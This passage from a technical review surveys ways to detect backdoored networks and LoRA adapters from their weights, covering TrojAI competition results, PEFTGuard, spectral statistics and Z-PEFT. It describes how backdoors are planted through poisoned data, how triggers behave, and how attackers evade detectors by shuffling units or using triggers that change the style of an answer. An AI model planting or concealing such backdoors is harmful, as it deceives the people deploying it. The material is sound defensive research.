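The last bracket is one number, the same for every model, so the learned constant can absorb it. Any boundary that separates clean from backdoored models before the subtraction therefore has an exact equivalent after it. For example, if a weight is 0.40 in the base model and exceeds 0.43 only in backdoored fine-tunes, then its change from the base exceeds 0.03 only in backdoored fine-tunes.

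Subtracting the base model's weights matters once the detector also normalizes. Suppose fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.40 to 0.43 in two models. In model A, the changes across the whole tensor have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a change of 0.03 stands out. Model B trained at a higher learning rate and its changes have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the same change is ordinary. Dividing each change by its model's standard deviation gives 3 for A and 0.5 for B. Without the subtraction, the base weights dominate the spread. If they have a standard deviation of 0.20, the normalized values are about 2.15 for A and 2.06 for B, which almost hides the difference between the two models.

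Huster and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they kept the normalization but left out the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering models and from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detectors.

Shin and colleagues examined the choice of reference more closely, though for a different purpose. They wanted to predict which 50 of 100 image classes a model had been fine-tuned on. They used a method from *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026), which multiplies one layer's weight matrix by a set of learned vectors, rescales the results separately for each model because the size of the weights varies between models, and gives them to a classifier. Shin and colleagues varied only what they subtracted from the matrix before the multiplication. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for fine-tunes of four base models.

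| Reference subtracted | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Random matrix of the same size as the base model's | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Base model | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Average of the siblings | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| Learned reference, starting from that average | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

Subtracting the base model helped greatly on two families, a little on the third and not at all on DINO. Another experiment replaced the reference with a trainable constant, which can do the same job as subtraction in a linear step. When the constant started at zero, accuracy on the ResNet family was 91.1%, the same as with no reference. So training may not find the right constant even where a classifier could in theory learn it.

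The siblings' average was about as good a reference as the base model, which is useful when the base model is unavailable. It removes the base weights and also any change that the fine-tunes have in common. Neyshabur and colleagues' distances suggest that this common part can be large. On clip art, a fine-tune was 157 from the base model. Two fine-tunes that had moved equally far in unrelated directions would be about 157 × √2 = 222 apart, but the measured distance was 178. (Both had trained on the same images, so they had more in common than two siblings from a hub would.)

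The usefulness of the average depends on the siblings belonging to the same family. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of the siblings with models from other families, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points. Replacing 10% lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

### Sorting the weights

For models without a common base, Huster and colleagues tried a crude remedy. They flattened each tensor into a list and sorted the values from smallest to largest. In the two-unit example, the matrices (2, −1), (0, 3) and (0, 3), (2, −1) both become −1, 0, 2, 3, so the swap no longer matters. The classifier then compares weights of the same rank, such as the hundredth-largest in each model. However, the matrix (3, 2), (0, −1) also gives the same list, although it computes a different function.

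They compared the detector with and without sorting on two kinds of population. The first came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with 250 labeled models per task. Its networks all started from random weights. The second came from an image-classification round of TrojAI, whose models were fine-tuned from standard pre-trained networks.

| Start | Network | Images | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
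|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network | MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet | CIFAR10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet | CIFAR100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Vision transformer | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pre-trained | MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pre-trained | ResNet | Street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pre-trained | Vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

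Sorting made the detector work on three of the four from-scratch populations. It hurt detection on the fine-tunes, presumably because it discarded positions that carried information. The two groups also differ in their images and triggers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Comparing sorted and unsorted scores within each row of the table gives safer evidence.

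How much sorting lowers detection scores on siblings is less certain than the last two rows suggest. On the competition's test server, the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 in that round, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In the question-answering round, though, sorting lowered the server score from 0.97 to 0.81.

Huster and colleagues then checked whether the detector had merely learned to recognize particular triggers. They trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and used two triggers, a checkerboard and a faint watermark. They trained the detector on half the clean networks and all those with one trigger, then tested it on the remaining clean networks and all those with the other trigger.

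Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63. With sorting, it was between 0.97 and 1.00 in three of the four cases and 0.83 in the fourth, a fully connected network with watermarks in training and checkerboards in the test. So these two different triggers left similar traces in the weights. However, the training and test models used the same images and architecture, and the unsorted detector fell to 0.52 in the one TrojAI round where the training and test models came from different distributions.

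### Features that ignore order

Some measurements of a weight matrix don't depend on the order of its rows and columns. The simplest is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It is √14, or about 3.7, for both versions of the two-unit example. The norm might be larger in backdoored models, since a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction.

Huster and colleagues found that the average tensor norm did not distinguish clean from backdoored ResNet models in the TrojAI image round. The averages overlapped so heavily that a threshold on them had an accuracy of 0.5. When the researchers instead gave the separate norm of every tensor to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, accuracy on held-out models rose to 0.64. The pattern across tensors therefore contains some information about backdoors that the average loses.

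A more ambitious remedy is a neural network that reads raw weights but whose output can't depend on their order. Reese and colleagues describe one from a TrojAI team at SRI, a research institute. The designers asked what a function of several inputs must look like if shuffling the inputs never changes its value. Up to squared terms, the answer is

f(x) = a + b·Σx + c·Σx² + d·(Σx)²

This function has four free coefficients for any number of inputs, while an unrestricted function of the same kind has 13 for three inputs and over a million for a thousand. Networks that process weight matrices extend the idea to rows and columns.

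Networks that read raw weights need a lot of memory. One that reads ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the team tried the raw-weight version only on small detectors of malicious PDF files. There it reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for a version that read histograms of the weights. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), which introduced networks of a related type, also leaves very large networks and transformers to future work.

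Another option is to undo the shuffling. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives algorithms that reorder one network's units to match a reference network without changing what it computes. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, but it did not reliably beat sorting. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) mentions another workaround, giving all the networks the same starting weights. Fine-tunes of the same published base model already share their starting weights.

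### Adapters and their factors

The two matrices of a LoRA adapter, B and A, are not directly comparable even between siblings. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of factors give the same adapter. With rank 1, let B be the column (2, 4) and A the row (3, 1). Their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Doubling B and halving A changes every stored number but not the product.

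*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) points out that an adapter's rows and columns generally can't be reordered without changing what the model does, because they have to match the base model's fixed order. A detector can therefore multiply out each adapter's factors and compare the products entry by entry.

Putterman and colleagues also consider a much shorter summary, the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. These are the same for every pair of factors that gives the same product, but they leave out a lot. For example, reversing the sign of B reverses the adapter's effect without changing the singular values.

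### An attacker who shuffles the units

Fine-tunes inherit the order of their hidden units from the base model, but an attacker can change that order after planting a backdoor without affecting the model's behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hides the backdoor from their weight-based methods, though not from two methods that compare the models' activations or outputs.

But the shuffle would be easy to notice. As the two-unit example shows, it produces large differences from the base model, and a developer who had only fine-tuned the model would have no obvious reason to do it. A defender with the base model could also try to restore the order with an alignment method like Ainsworth and colleagues' before comparing weights. That should be easier than aligning two networks trained from separate random starts, because most of the suspect model's units would still closely resemble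 the base model's.

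## What did the TrojAI competition's model populations show?

A linear classifier over weights needs dozens of labeled siblings, and few research groups can afford to train that many. For IARPA's TrojAI programme, a team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models and ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the team trained 19,264 models for the competition and planted a backdoor in about half of them. The models ranged in size from networks of a few layers that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

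### How a round worked

The competition ran in rounds, each covering one kind of model and usually one task. The testers split each round's models into a training set, which they published with its labels, and test and holdout sets, which they kept on their own servers. Each model came with a few clean examples from its training data, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which used TrojAI models to test another detector.

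Competing teams built a detector from the training set and sent it to NIST as a self-contained software package, at most about once every 12 hours. The detector had to return a probability that each test model had a backdoor. NIST ran the package on its own machines with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The testers did not hand out the test models, even unlabeled, because teams could then have examined suspicious ones by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work unattended.

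The holdout set guarded against teams tuning their detectors to the test set. A team that submits often can do this by trial and error, without seeing the test models, and its test score would then be much better than its score on the holdout models.

The testers deliberately shrank the training sets over the years to encourage detectors that need fewer examples. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 labeled models. A round on network traffic in February 2024 had 48, and a round on language models in October 2024 had 11.

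### Cross-entropy

The leaderboard reported the AUC and a second score, cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities themselves as well as on their order. If a detector gives a model a probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(p) if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

Cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In the early rounds, a team "beat" the round by scoring below half of that, about 0.345.

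The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply with confidence. It is 2.3 for a clean model rated 0.9 and 6.9 for one rated 0.999. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities. With a cap of 0.95, for example, the penalty is 0.05 for a correct answer at the cap and never more than 3.0 for a wrong one. Teams put so much effort into this kind of adjustment that the programme eventually made AUC its main score.

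Cross-entropy still matters when screening a single model because it gets worse when the scores of a whole test set shift, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' tests, while the AUC stays the same.

### Which models were siblings?

The linear classifier's published leaderboard results cover six rounds.

| Round | Task | Architectures | Training models | Test models | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
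| 10 (Aug 2022) | Finding objects in images | 2 | 144 | 144 | Pre-trained |
| 11 (Sep 2022) | Classifying images | 3 | 288 | 216 | Pre-trained |
| 13 (Feb 2023) | Finding objects in images | 3 | 121 | 185 | Pre-trained |
| 14 (Jul 2023) | Crossing a grid with lava | 2 | 238 | 238 | Random |
| 15 (Aug 2023) | Answering questions about a text | 3 | 120 | 240 | Pre-trained |
| 16 (Aug 2023) | Crossing a grid with randomly placed lava | 2 | 222 | 296 | Random |

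In rounds 14 and 16, the models steered a simulated agent to a goal, and the trigger made the agent walk into lava. In round 14, the trigger was a change to the numbers the agent received about its surroundings. In round 16, it was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that can also occur by chance.

The sources disagree somewhat about the last column of the table. Reese and colleagues write that the testers trained models from scratch whenever they could, to make detection harder, and name object detectors and large language models as exceptions. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* describes all the vision and language models as fine-tunes of standard pre-trained models and only the lava agents as starting from random weights. The table matches this second description.

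The classifier's results support this second account for these six rounds. Leaving out the subtraction of the base model changed its scores in rounds 10, 11, 13 and 15, but in rounds 14 and 16 both scores stayed the same to two decimals, as they should if there was no base model to subtract. In the first image rounds, in 2020 and early 2021, the networks were small enough to train from scratch, each from its own random seed, so they were not siblings.

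Each sibling family was also smaller than a round. The linear classifier has to be trained separately for each architecture, so the 120 training models in round 15 provide about 40 per family, half of them clean.

### Results by round

The table below compares the linear classifier with the best competing entry on the leaderboard. It also gives the AUC of a pipeline from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley. The pipeline summarizes each layer's weights in statistics such as the minimum, mean, spread, norms and largest singular values, then trains a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on these statistics to separate clean from backdoored models.

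| Round | Linear classifier, AUC | Linear classifier, cross-entropy | Weight statistics, AUC | Best other entry, AUC | Best other entry, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 | – | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.10 | – | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
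| 16 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 17 | – | – | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | – | – | 0.72 | – | – |

The linear classifier matched or beat its competitors by AUC in rounds 10, 11 and 14, and had the lower cross-entropy in round 15. It used the same procedure in every round, whereas the competitors mostly tailored their methods to each one.

In round 16, the classifier ranked most backdoored agents above most clean ones, with an AUC of 0.89. But its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than that of a detector that always answers 0.5, so its probabilities were useless as they stood.

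The perfect score in round 14 is harder to explain, because those agents started from random weights and the unsorted classifier had failed on three of the four image populations trained that way. The backdoor may have shifted whole groups of weights in the same direction, which would show up at every position however the units were ordered. Huster and colleagues do not discuss this.

The models in rounds 12, 17 and 18 were malware detectors. The weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 on round 12, which covered PDF files, and on round 17, which covered Android apps. On round 18, whose models looked for traffic from networks of hijacked computers, the AUC fell to 0.72. That round had only 48 training models, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The testers repeated the task a month later with 384 training models, after also randomizing the network addresses in the data, and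 still only one team produced detectors that met a lowered threshold for NIST's later analysis. Those detectors' AUC averaged 0.81.

### Round 13

All seven configurations of the linear classifier failed in round 13, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56 and higher cross-entropy than a constant prediction of 0.5. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to the training and test models coming from different distributions and having different triggers.

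Round 13 had the same task as round 10, where the classifier had done well. But round 10 had used two architectures and a single image dataset, while round 13 mixed architectures and datasets, including scenes from a video game and photographs of circuit boards. The triggers were coloured polygons, some with a texture. NIST's analysis also suggests that the mix of datasets mattered, since the accuracy of ICSI's detectors depended on which image dataset a model had trained on, while the winning team's accuracy did not.

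The winners, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, didn't compare weights at all. Their detector, ODSCAN, uses trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that sets off the backdoor. For object detectors it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the suspect on a few clean images and pick the pairs of object classes that an attack most likely involves, such as cats that the model should report as dogs.
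2. Place a patch near the cats and adjust its pixels step by step, so that the suspect becomes more and more inclined to answer "dog". Allow only polygon shapes.
3. After a few steps, keep only the places in the image where the model's confidence in "dog" stands out, and continue there.
4. Flag the suspect if the finished patch works often enough and with enough confidence.

The last step is needed because an optimized patch can fool a clean object detector too, in some cases more than half the time. Limiting shapes and narrowing the search also save ODSCAN time. Scanners designed for image classifiers needed 50 hours per model on average, but the rules for round 10 allowed ten minutes.

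ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.93 in round 13. The next-best approach, which used statistics on which objects a suspect confuses when a candidate trigger is present, reached about 0.76. ODSCAN searches for a trigger and does not have to learn from siblings how a backdoor appears in the weights, so it matters less that the training models were trained on other images. It also did well in round 10, where weight-based detection worked, with an AUC of 0.95. However, ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a patch. Purdue's researchers justify this by noting that most backdoors in object detectors have to work on physical objects.

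### Did the detectors overfit?

In the early image rounds, Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors overfit their training models and whether detectors that suited one round failed on the next.

To check for overfitting, the organizers ran the round 4 submissions on that round's training, test and holdout models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the others, and it met the round's target. None of the teams shown scored much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submission did not seem to inflate the leaderboard. However, the check covered only one round, and later rounds attracted many more submissions. NIST's analysis found 96 detectors from six teams good enough to include in round 11, and 120 from ten teams in round 12.

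For the second problem, the testers ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds, all of them image classifiers. One team's round-3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors did well on their own rounds, and by round 4 some also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. NIST's analysts later tried to run older detectors on round 11, but a newer version of the underlying software library prevented them from loading the models.

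These results qualify the claim that linear classification works across domains. Huster and colleagues applied the same procedure everywhere but trained a new classifier for each round and architecture, so only the procedure transferred. A detector from SRI for the lava agents came closer to real transfer. It measures how strongly an agent's choices react to small changes in what the agent observes. Its AUC was 0.99 on round 14 and, without retuning, 0.98 on round 16.

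### Model size and spare capacity

According to the final report's executive summary, weight analysis is best on small models and much weaker on large ones. The direct evidence is an ICSI experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection accuracy fell as models grew. ICSI's explanation is that a small network has to change some weights a lot to learn the trigger, while a large one can spread the change over many weights so that none stands out.

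ICSI cautions that part of the decline may come from larger models yielding more statistics, which means the detector needs more training models to avoid fitting noise. It also notes that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

A backdoor may also be easier to detect when the task is hard enough to use a network's full capacity, because the backdoor then has to disturb weights that matter to the task. On an easier task, weights that contribute little can absorb it. Huster and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this in round 9, where question-answering backdoors were easier to find in the simpler architectures. They suggest giving models no more capacity than their task requires, a defence that no one seems to have tried in the competition.

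NIST's analysis of the better detectors in each round lets us check both ideas, though it pools weight analysis with other methods. The number of classes that a model distinguishes is a rough measure of how hard its task is:

| Models | Detectors' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Round 11, fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| Round 11, more than 15 classes | 87% |
| Round 13, fewer than 6 classes | 73% |
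| Round 13, 6 classes or more | 83% |

These numbers fit the idea of spare capacity, but the evidence on size alone is mixed. MobileNet v2 was by far the smallest architecture in round 11, but it was the hardest for ICSI's detectors, which were right on 77% of MobileNets and 88% of the much larger ResNet-50s. Another team's figures were 67% and 95%. In the PDF round, accuracy was 83% on networks with seven layers and 90% on shallower ones, but in the Android round it was 95% on the deeper networks and 87% on the shallower ones. NIST's analysts concluded that the choice among well-known architectures often made little difference. Size probably matters most across the much wider range from networks of a few layers to language models, but no experiment has compared networks across that range while holding everything else constant.

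### The language-model rounds

In April 2024 the testers released a round of fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights, 12 for training and 12 for testing. Two detectors had an AUC of 1.00, and neither compared sibling models.

Both detectors relied on memorization. The attack paired a fixed trigger with a fixed response, and the models learned both phrases almost by heart. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would continue with the other two words. BAIT, a detector from Purdue, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible response and flags the model if the model predicts every following word with near certainty. SRI's detector looks for sequences that a model has memorized suspiciously well.

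The testers then kept the trigger as a fixed phrase but had it change the character of the answer instead of producing a set text. For example, a model would answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements were often new and suited to the question, so detectors had no fixed response to recover. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, with 11 training models and 136 test models, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6. Their cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. NIST's analysts left the round out of their study because the detectors were too weak to learn anything from.

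Eleven labeled models, some of them clean, are too few for the linear classifier, which generally needs about 50. The round therefore provides little evidence about whether comparing weights could work on language models given a large family of siblings.

### A competition round and a model hub

A screener who picks a fine-tune from a hub faces a different population from the one in a TrojAI round.

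The most obvious difference is that about half of the competition's models had backdoors. A detector trained on such a set learns to give probabilities that are right for that proportion. Suppose it gives a suspect model a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one model in 1,000 on the hub has a backdoor, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 999, or a probability just under 1%. The detector would still rank models in the same order, but the cross-entropies in the table would not carry over.

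The testers also tried to make their clean models unusually well behaved. They required high accuracy, because a badly trained model makes errors that look like the effects of a trigger. They trained models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a clean model. Even so, false positives were a problem throughout the programme. The testers left another 28,235 trained models out of the competition because the models missed the accuracy criteria for release or were surplus. Model hubs don't filter their models this way. The labels were also wrong at least once, when round 5 included poisoned models labeled clean.

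Within a round, the same team built the clean and backdoored models with the same tools, and the training set usually included the kinds of trigger used in the test, which a screener can't know in advance. The test models also normally shared one task, while fine-tunes on a hub serve many. Round 13 introduced only some of this variety, with new triggers and a different mix of images for a single task, but that was enough to make the linear classifier perform no better than guessing.

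## Can a trained classifier spot backdoored LoRA adapters?

LoRA trains only a small addition to a frozen base model, so a research group can produce hundreds of clean and backdoored siblings, far more than TrojAI's language-model rounds provided.

An adapter is also already a weight delta, so a defender doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to get one. The file is small, at about 1% of the size of the model according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025).

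The Hugging Face Hub hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The researchers collected those for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which had the most public adapters of any base model at the time. They removed adapters with no licence information, unsupported features or broken weights. The remaining 958 differed in rank and in the layers they changed.

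Collecting siblings by searching for a base model's name will gather many adapters that are not siblings. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched the hub for adapters to two base-model families and drew 80 at random. Only six passed its checks for the base it had searched for, and 66% of those that loaded belonged to a different base. Many of these would work well on their real base, such as a later version of the same model.

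### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

Three published detectors train a meta-classifier on labeled adapters, and they differ mainly in how much of the weight delta they keep. PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues, keeps nearly all of it. It reads changes to attention, the part of a language model in which each token gathers information from other tokens. Each attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. PEFTGuard normally works on two of them:

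1. It multiplies out B and A for the query and value matrices of every layer. The products have the same size whatever the adapter's rank.
2. It stacks them. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers.
3. A convolutional layer, which applies one small set of weights to patch after patch, shrinks the stack. Ordinary neural-network layers then compute "clean" or "backdoored".

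When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages each region, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. A layer that keeps each region's maximum reached 89%. This suggests the evidence of a backdoor is in small areas of unusual change, which averaging obscures.

Their benchmark, PADBench, contains 5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored adapters. Of the total, 9,300 are for Llama-2-7B and the rest are for eight other base models. A typical group has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters with the same base, task and recipe. Both halves train on random samples of the same dataset, but the attacker poisons 5% of the training examples for the backdoored half. On a news-sorting task, the clean adapters were 94.0% accurate and the backdoored ones between 93.8% and 94.3%, so task accuracy does not reveal which adapters are backdoored.

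Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 80% of a group of adapters and tested it on the other 20%. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 98.3% to 100% and its AUC was at least 0.984. They also tested MNTD, an older detector that learns from models' answers to tuned queries, after adapting it to read a model's internal representations. MNTD had an AUC of 0.94 on film-review classifiers but 0.51 on adapters that follow free-form instructions, where PEFTGuard scored 1.00.

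The PEFTGuard classifier seems to detect traces of poisoned training data whether or not the poison produced a working backdoor. One group of adapters in PADBench uses AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The backdoors in this group hardly work, with an average attack success rate of 0.11, but PEFTGuard still classified every test adapter in the group correctly.

### Singular values

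The other two detectors reduce each weight delta to a short description of its singular values. Any matrix M can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are input directions at right angles to one another and the u's are output directions, also at right angles. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, stretched by the factor σ₁. The σ's are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and the full list is the matrix's spectrum. A delta of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero, however large the matrix is.

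Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, which also equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …);
- energy concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), the share of the total that belongs to the largest value;
- spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. It is low when a few values dominate and high when all are similar;
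- kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are extreme and the rest are close together.

Take two deltas whose singular values both add up to 10.

| | Concentrated: 7, 1, 1, 1 | Spread out: 3, 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 7 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Energy concentration | 0.70 | 0.30 |
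| Spectral entropy | 0.94 | 1.37 |

Four values can have an entropy of at most 1.39, so the second spectrum is almost flat. Kurtosis is calculated from the matrix entries themselves. Nine 0s and one 1 have a kurtosis of 8.1, while five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect backdoored adapters to resemble the left-hand column because a backdoor is one simple rule, "if the trigger is present, produce this response". Learning that rule should change the weights mostly along a single direction, whereas an ordinary task requires many different adjustments.

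### Twenty numbers per adapter

Their detector computes the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, then standardizes the resulting 20 numbers and feeds them to a logistic regression. After calibrating it on the 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, they tested it on 50 more of each kind. Every backdoored adapter scored above every clean one, on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

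The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered only Llama-3.2-3B. It computed the statistics on the sum of the four matrices, which gave five numbers per adapter, and reached 97% accuracy, with one false positive and two missed backdoors. Its worked example can't come from a real adapter. The largest singular value is 8.5 and the concentration is 0.92, so the singular values must add up to about 9.2, but the Frobenius norm is listed as 12.3, and it can never exceed that sum.

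The perfect result comes from small test sets. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty.

All the benchmark adapters have rank 16 and target layer 21, which is also the layer the detector reads. To justify this choice, the researchers measured how separable the two classes were at several layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less, with layer 21 scoring 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32, although the researchers had argued in the first version that the backdoor would blend into the noise at rank 32. A screener can't assume that an adapter from an unknown source will have its strongest signal at layer 21.

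### Could something other than the poison separate the classes?

The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets that include general instructions, school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. The backdoored ones respond to a rare token such as "cf" or a phrase such as "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The paper doesn't name the datasets behind the backdoored adapters or state whether they were trained with the same learning rate and number of steps as the clean ones.

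This leaves room for an explanation unrelated to triggers. For instance, if the backdoored adapters had trained for more steps, their updates would probably be larger, and the Frobenius norm alone might separate them from the clean ones. Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem in MNTD, whose scores varied with training length. PADBench guards against this better because its clean and backdoored adapters share datasets and recipes.

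One experiment does tie the leading direction to the poison. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the largest singular direction of the output matrix in their Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED", the attacker's intended response, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 with 1% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. A difference in dataset or training length would not easily explain this trend.

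At 1% poisoning, though, the attacker's word was almost always missing. The detector scored perfectly on the test, so it must have caught those adapters too. The spectrum may change before the word becomes readable, or the detector may have used some other difference between the clean and poisoned adapters. Training clean and poisoned adapters in matched pairs would settle this.

In a further analysis, the researchers compared the average statistics of 2,104 adapters, rating similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Pairs with the same base model averaged 0.32 and pairs with different ones −0.15. They conclude that a backdoor shifts an adapter's position within its family and that poisoned adapters form no universal cluster. The detector therefore needs a new labeled collection for each base model. PEFTGuard likewise needs a new classifier whenever its input size changes. Model size can also matter.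 One weight statistic that Lelle tried separated adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

### One spectrum per attention head

Z-PEFT, which Pitzalis and colleagues published in August 2026, describes an adapter with more than 20 numbers but far fewer than a billion. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own rows of the query and value matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so each head's rows form a block of 128 by 4,096 weights. A summary of the whole matrix could hide a backdoor that is obvious in the blocks of the few heads it uses.

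For each attention head, Z-PEFT takes the query delta, the value delta and their sum, and describes each of these three blocks with 16 numbers. Eight are the block's largest singular values. The others include energy concentration, spectral entropy, kurtosis (here computed over the singular values instead of the weights) and the stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁², which estimates how many directions carry the change. The stable rank is 1.06 for the concentrated spectrum in the example above and 2.89 for the spread-out one. With 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, an adapter becomes a list of 49,152 numbers, which a logistic regression classifies.

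The method finds the singular values of the large blocks without building them. It factors B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves lengths, so the block has the same nonzero singular values as the much smaller matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, whose size depends on the adapter's rank.

Z-PEFT uses far less memory and training time than PEFTGuard. PEFTGuard's input takes about 4 GiB per adapter, so the 850 training adapters in one experiment would have needed 3.3 TiB of memory. The Z-PEFT features for the same adapters took 164 MiB. Z-PEFT finished training in 31 minutes, while PEFTGuard had completed almost three passes through the data when Pitzalis and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours.

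On unseen adapters from configurations it was trained on, Z-PEFT had an overall AUC of 0.999. In an analysis of its decisions, concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the rank estimates contributed most, while the singular values themselves and the norms generally contributed less. No single layer or head dominated.

### Attacks missing from training

A more realistic test is to train a detector on one attack and try it on others. PADBench has four attacks on its news-sorting task that all make the model answer "World". One inserts a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, and another inserts a rare word such as "cf" or "mn". The other two rewrite the whole text, one into a particular sentence structure and the other into biblical style. All four share the same 250 clean adapters, so only the backdoored half changes between attacks.

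Each cell in the table gives Z-PEFT's AUC, then PEFTGuard's. Pitzalis and colleagues took PEFTGuard's results from Sun and colleagues' paper but swapped the training and test attacks. The table uses the original pairing.

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
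| Rare word | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Both detectors are nearly perfect on the attack they trained on and weaker on most of the others. Over the 12 pairs in which the training and test attacks differ, Z-PEFT averages 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815. Z-PEFT scores higher on eight of these pairs, but PEFTGuard does better on two of the three unseen attacks after training on the fixed sentence. Detectors trained on either of the two attacks that rewrite the text also detect the other well, perhaps because both attacks train the model to react to the form of a whole passage. The rare word is the hardest unseen attack to detect, and Z-PEFT does little better than guessing on it after training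 on sentence structure.

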